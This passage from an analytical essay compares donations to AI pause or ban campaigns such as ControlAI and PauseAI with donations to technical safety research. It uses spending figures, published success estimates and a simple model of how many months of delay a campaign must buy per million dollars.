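| Ordinary legislators | A professional lobby, with members in their districts | One clear demand, and supporters in both parties |
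| Ministers and presidential advisers | An expert institute that employs former officials | Evidence they can check quickly |
| AI companies | A staff or professional association | Members whom the company would struggle to replace |
| Chinese leaders | A scientific association with Chinese members | Independence from the American government |
| Voters | A membership movement, alongside unions and other established groups | Local members, small donations and good conduct |

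A disruptive group isn't the best choice for any of them. It may help others by getting the subject into the news, but a resignation and an essay in autumn 2026 brought it much more coverage.

FLI comes closest to doing everything, since it collects scientists' signatures, lobbies, advertises and funds PauseAI. This is efficient but risky. If a PauseAI chapter disgraced itself, reporters could trace its funding to FLI and ask the scientists who signed FLI's statement to comment. The landmine campaign had a safer arrangement, a coalition of separate organisations with a common demand. Each group could keep its own name, leaders and accounts, and could drop a partner without collapsing.

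Separate organisations cost more to run than a single one, and good founders are scarce. Opponents will also treat the organisations as one movement whenever it suits them, so the groups should agree in advance what each will do in the first hours after a threat or an attack, including who calls the police and who speaks to the press.

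## Comparing a dollar for campaigning with a dollar for research

A donor who fears superintelligence can fund more safety research or campaigns that might give researchers more time. Nobody knows how much either reduces the danger, but simple arithmetic can show how much time a campaign would have to gain to be the better choice.

### Current spending

Funders have increased safety grants quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), in 2024 the largest funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

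The total for all funders is less certain. The rows of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to each other. The 2026 figure includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. The totals leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research, which could be very large. They include policy work and some efforts to restrict AI, so they overstate what donors spend on research.

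Campaigns for a pause or ban publish much less about their budgets. MIRI (2025) set a fundraising target of $6 million to support its plans for 2026, the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign cost $8 million, and PauseAI has averaged $200,000 a year. These add up to about $14 million, excluding ControlAI, PauseAI US and the Future of Life Institute's other campaigning. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be about 2% of expected safety grants.

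The AI industry spends more on politics than the campaigners do, but less than donors spend on safety. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million in political donations from AI developers, their leaders and their investors before the midterms.

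| Activity | Amount | Period | Main omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety grants | $1.85 billion | Expected in 2026 | Companies' and governments' own research |
| Campaigns for a pause or ban | $14 million | Latest figures for three groups | ControlAI, PauseAI US, most of the Future of Life Institute's campaigning |
| Federal lobbying on AI | Almost $130 million | 2025 | Lobbying of states and foreign governments; public relations |
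| Political donations from the AI industry | Over $180 million | Before the 2026 midterms | Donations after September |

Both industry figures include Anthropic, which is asking for mandatory safety testing, so neither measures opposition to a pause. Lobbying has also grown since 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) puts Meta's spending in the same quarter at $5.9 million, though Meta lobbies about much besides AI.

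Totals from the same lobbying disclosures don't always match. POGO's growth rates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) add up to $4.4 million. These totals are good enough to show that safety grants are many times larger than pause campaigns, but not to support much finer comparisons.

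### ControlAI's 10%

The boldest published estimate is in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour of ControlAI. They give their organisation about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence (ASI) with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, six to brief state legislators, $16 million of advertising, and work in the other G7 countries to match what ControlAI does in Britain.

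A footnote admits that the probabilities come "mostly" from "gut feeling", and lists six barriers:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its forecasts of costs, such as the price of reaching people with advertisements, are roughly right.
- It can keep raising money at this scale.
- Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
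- Governments understand the danger well enough to pass a ban that works.
- The United States and China join, or the other countries are strong enough to deter anyone who doesn't.

ControlAI would need an average chance of 68% of passing each barrier to have an overall chance of 10%. If its chance at each barrier were 50%, its overall chance would be 1.6%. The last barrier looks much harder than the rest. If ControlAI had a 10% chance of passing that one and a 68% chance of passing each of the others, its overall chance would be about 1.5%.

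Campaigns are also far from clearing the fourth barrier, since fewer than 0.5% of Americans named advances in technology as the country's main problem in June. Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. By their cautious estimate, $16 million of advertising would reach each American adult about three times, so they would concentrate the advertising on 5% or 10% of adults. That could create a constituency, but it probably wouldn't make superintelligence one of the country's top ten issues.

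ControlAI also hopes to increase its supporters to 2 million within a year. About 2% currently act when it asks them to contact a politician, so each request would produce around 40,000 messages. *Writing Your Representatives* estimated that it takes about 2.2 million messages to change the result of one vote in Congress. To change one result, ControlAI would have to make a request every week for about a year without its supporters tiring of it, so most of its influence would have to come from the briefings.

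Miotti and colleagues first published the estimate on LessWrong, an online forum, under the title *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One commenter asked for evidence that they had made good forecasts before. Another asked why the larger budget would give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. Miotti and colleagues replied that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers, and they changed the title. The agreement is weak evidence, because two colleagues who designed the same plan are likely to make the same mistakes.

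If the estimate is right, the first $50 million a year would buy 0.2 percentage points per million, and the next $450 million only 0.04 per million. A donor to an already large campaign should therefore expect less than a quarter of the headline rate. The first few million may also buy less than 0.2 points each, since ControlAI thinks it needs about $50 million a year to have a real chance.

### A million people in Westminster

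PauseAI UK has described a scenario in which an AI catastrophe brings a million people to a march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. A LessWrong commenter put the likelihood at 0.5% by multiplying three rough guesses: a 50% chance that PauseAI's protests keep doubling every seven months, a 10% chance of a suitable warning shot, and a 10% chance that the government responds.

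Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK objected that the last two guesses are not independent, because a government is much more likely to respond after a catastrophe. He would put the chance of a warning shot at 30%. If the government then had an even chance of acting, the result would be 7.5%, fifteen times the original estimate. Miller is right that the last guess should assume the catastrophe has happened. But even if protests kept doubling until early 2029, they would draw only about 10,000 people, so the catastrophe would have to increase turnout a hundredfold.

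Neither result estimates the chance that a pause will happen or that PauseAI will cause one. The commenter pointed out that a huge march might happen without PauseAI, and that Britain has limited influence over a treaty.

Miller also made a forecast that is more useful to donors. He gave PauseAI UK, with its current staff and funding, a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers, each giving five hours a month, before AI transforms society. With ten staff, he put the chance at 50%. About 100 people reliably took part in the chapter's activities, so both estimates look optimistic. But donors can compare the chance of the same outcome with and without the extra money, and anyone can check progress by counting volunteers.

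Donors to research have no better estimate of what a dollar achieves. Coefficient Giving describes the dollars it commits as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it finds. That total measures how much research it funds, but not how much each grant improves safety.

### A worked example

Suppose a donor gives the same amount every year until superintelligence arrives. The amount of safety work researchers finish in time is the time available multiplied by their effort per year:

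(t + ax)(e + b(M − x))

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t | Months until superintelligence without the donor | 24 |
| e | Research effort per year without the donor | 100 units |
| M | The donor's yearly budget, in millions of dollars | 10 |
| x | The part of the budget that goes to campaigning | 0 to 10 |
| a | Months gained per $1 million of campaigning | Unknown |
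| b | Research effort added per $1 million | 1 unit |

If the whole budget goes to research, the total is 24 months × 110 units of effort = 2,640. Moving a small sum to campaigning loses 24 per $1 million, because one unit of effort would have continued for 24 months. It gains 110a per $1 million, because all 110 units continue for the extra time. The first dollar therefore does more good in campaigning if a is above 24/110, or about 0.22 months (under seven days) of delay per $1 million.

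The threshold rises as the donor moves more money to campaigning, because less research remains to use the extra time and each unit of research given up would have lasted longer. The donor should spend the whole budget on campaigning only if a is above 24/90, about 0.27 months or eight days. Between the two thresholds the donor should split the money, though this gains very little. At a = 0.24, spending everything on either one gives 2,640, and an even split gives 2,646.

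Research and campaigning each make the other more valuable. If other donors doubled the research effort to 200 units, an extra month would produce twice as much work, and the first threshold would fall to three and a half days. Research grants are likewise worth more if researchers will have longer to use them. In this example, a donor with $100 million a year should never give it all to campaigning, however effective the campaign, because too little research would be left to benefit from the extra time.

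The example exaggerates the donor's effect, since $10 million increases all safety research by a tenth. If one unit is $1 million of grants, the real field has about 1,850 units, and the first threshold falls to 0.013 months, or about nine hours. This assumes that the next research dollar is as productive as the average one. If a donor can find research 18 times as productive as the average grant, the threshold rises back to about seven days. Choosing research well could therefore matter as much as choosing between research and campaigning.

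The same test applies to ControlAI's plan. Giving $50 million a year to research would increase effort by about 2.7%, which is worth the same as 2.7% more time, or 0.65 months. If a ban would last five years, ControlAI would match that by raising the chance of a ban by 1.1 percentage points. Its own estimate is nine times as high, so the plan could still beat research even if that estimate is much too high, though research narrowly wins if it is ten times too high.

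PauseAI UK costs about $130,000 a year. If we take the commenter's 0.5% as the difference the chapter makes, British-led talks would need a 1.4% chance of producing a two-year pause for it to match average research. With the invented field of 100 units, they would need a 24% chance. Only the lower figure seems possible, though organising a march of a million people would probably cost far more than PauseAI UK spends now.

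### Changing the inputs

| Change to the example | First-dollar threshold per $1 million |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.6 days |
| Extra research money is half as productive | 3.5 days |
| Only half of useful research can continue during the extra time | 13 days |
| Superintelligence is 6 months away | 1.7 days |
| Superintelligence is 5 years away | 17 days |
| The donor saves 35 cents in tax per dollar given to research | 9.7 days |
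| The field has 1,850 units of effort | 9 hours |

Each extra dollar for safety research will probably achieve less than the last, because the field is shorter of people than of money. More funding may raise salaries or move researchers between organisations without producing much more research. The shortage of people could get worse if funding grows. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year across all causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well. If even a small part reached safety research, an extra dollar would buy less research, while an extra month to do the research would become more valuable.

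Campaigns have diminishing returns too. A second briefing may repeat the first, and extra calls brought little benefit in the Michigan experiment. But pause campaigns have so little money that most are probably less affected by this than the big research groups are. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is several times any plausible estimate of what all the pause campaigns together spend in a year.

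A pause could also stop useful research. Current models give safety researchers plenty to study, but if they learned nothing without more capable ones, the extra time would be worthless in this calculation, and no campaign for a pause could beat a research grant. A treaty that also banned many kinds of AI research could easily stop some safety work, so the wording of its exemptions could change the value of a campaign by a factor of two or more.

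Shorter timelines make each day gained more valuable, because it is a larger share of the time left, but they also make it harder to gain any. The fastest campaigns for other causes took about three years to get a government or legislature to act, so a new campaign might gain nothing in six months. New research organisations are also slow to start, even when they are funded quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, but the institute still has to recruit them. If time is very short, donors should choose groups that already have staff and a plan, whether they do research or campaign.

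Tax treatment is one reason to prefer research. Gifts to ControlAI are not tax deductible in the United States or Britain, while gifts to many research charities are. For the donor in the table, a deductible gift to research can be about 50% larger for the same after-tax cost.

### A campaign that backfires

Suppose a campaign costing $1 million a year has a 1% chance of delaying superintelligence by 30 months. The expected delay is 0.3 months, which is above the threshold in the original example. If the campaign also has a 1% chance of making governments race and bringing superintelligence forward by 12 months, the expected delay falls to 0.18 months, and research becomes the better choice.

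One commenter on ControlAI's estimate thinks this is the likely result. The commenter argues that warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI could be will want it for themselves. ControlAI replied that Sam Altman was already an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei already an AI researcher, so both did roughly what one would have expected from their careers. It expects democratic governments to be more cautious because many people share in their decisions.

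ControlAI's reply explains why the founders were tempted to build AI, but a president's job also rewards power. Another commenter offered the better defence that many powerful people already know about AI, so campaigners can no longer do much harm by telling them. Trump, for example, was talking about winning superintelligence without any prompting from ControlAI. Campaigns are probably most likely to backfire in countries whose leaders haven't yet considered a national AI project.

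### If the safety problem is hard

The formula measures how much research is gained but doesn't account for how much is enough. A campaign that costs $10 million a year and has a 10% chance of adding 24 months gains an average of 0.24 months per $1 million, the same as research in the original example. But the two choices lead to very different chances of finishing the necessary work.

| Work needed for safe superintelligence | Chance of finishing if the donor funds research | Chance of finishing if the donor funds the campaign |
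| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,600 units | 100% | 10% |
| 4,000 units | 0% | 10% |

Without the donor's money, researchers finish 2,400 units of research. If solving the problem takes slightly more than that, a research grant is enough, and funding a campaign instead is a reckless gamble. But a modest grant can't make up a large shortfall, so in that case a campaign is the only chance left, even though it is still a gamble.

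Donors who don't know which row applies to them have another reason to fund better ways of measuring safety, because the results would show how much work remains. The formula also leaves out the value of delaying extinction without preventing it, and the people who would die waiting for better medicine.

### Dividing people

The same calculation works for careers. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 equally good researchers, one person does 0.1% of the work. Over 24 months, that equals about 18 more hours of work from everyone in the field. A researcher who leaves to campaign must therefore delay superintelligence by at least that long to make up for the lost research. Someone who would otherwise have started a laboratory of 50 people must delay it by over a month.

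Very few individuals could expect to cause a month's delay. Even Amodei's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks gained only two or three days overall, by the AI Futures Project's estimate. A talented campaigner could more realistically aim for eighteen hours, but an ordinary volunteer is unlikely to achieve that. So exceptional researchers and research founders should usually stay in research, unless they have an unusual chance to influence a government.

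For someone who would never do safety research, the threshold is zero, so campaigning is worthwhile if it gains any time at all. Many campaign jobs are also open to people whom research groups wouldn't hire. ControlAI's successful employee in Canada had no previous policy experience. Miotti and colleagues say that even a new graduate can be assigned to increase one of their measures, such as the number of politicians who speak publicly about extinction after a briefing.

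This makes expanding a campaign cheaper than its salaries suggest, at least at first. With a budget of $50 million a year, ControlAI would pay its advertising staff $100,000 to $200,000, and it expects to compete mostly with private companies for them. But if a campaign hires someone who could have run a research organisation, it should also count the lost research, which won't appear in its accounts.

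### The number donors need most

The most important unknown is *a*, the time a campaign gains per dollar. Reasonable people disagree about its value by a factor of a hundred, and some think it is negative, whereas estimates of the safety field's size might be wrong by a factor of two or three. How hard the safety problem is may matter as much as *a*, but no donor can find that out before choosing a grant.

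A donor can't measure *a* directly, but can estimate it for a specific policy from how long the policy would delay superintelligence and how much the campaign would raise its chance of becoming law. For example, Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period for new models to delay superintelligence by 126 days. A campaign for that law costing $10 million a year would match average research if it raised the chance of passage by about 3 percentage points. In the original example, the campaign would have to raise that chance by 58 points.

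For the first part, the donor should ask forecasters who use different models. For the second, the donor could pay independent forecasters to estimate the law's chances with and without the grant. ControlAI's plan to work in a few American states would also suit a randomised test. It could choose six of twelve suitable states at random and compare them with the other six. This would miss small effects but could reveal one of 50 percentage points.

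The forecasters should also estimate how likely the campaign is to speed AI up. If the donor asks them only about the chance of success, *a* can never be negative.
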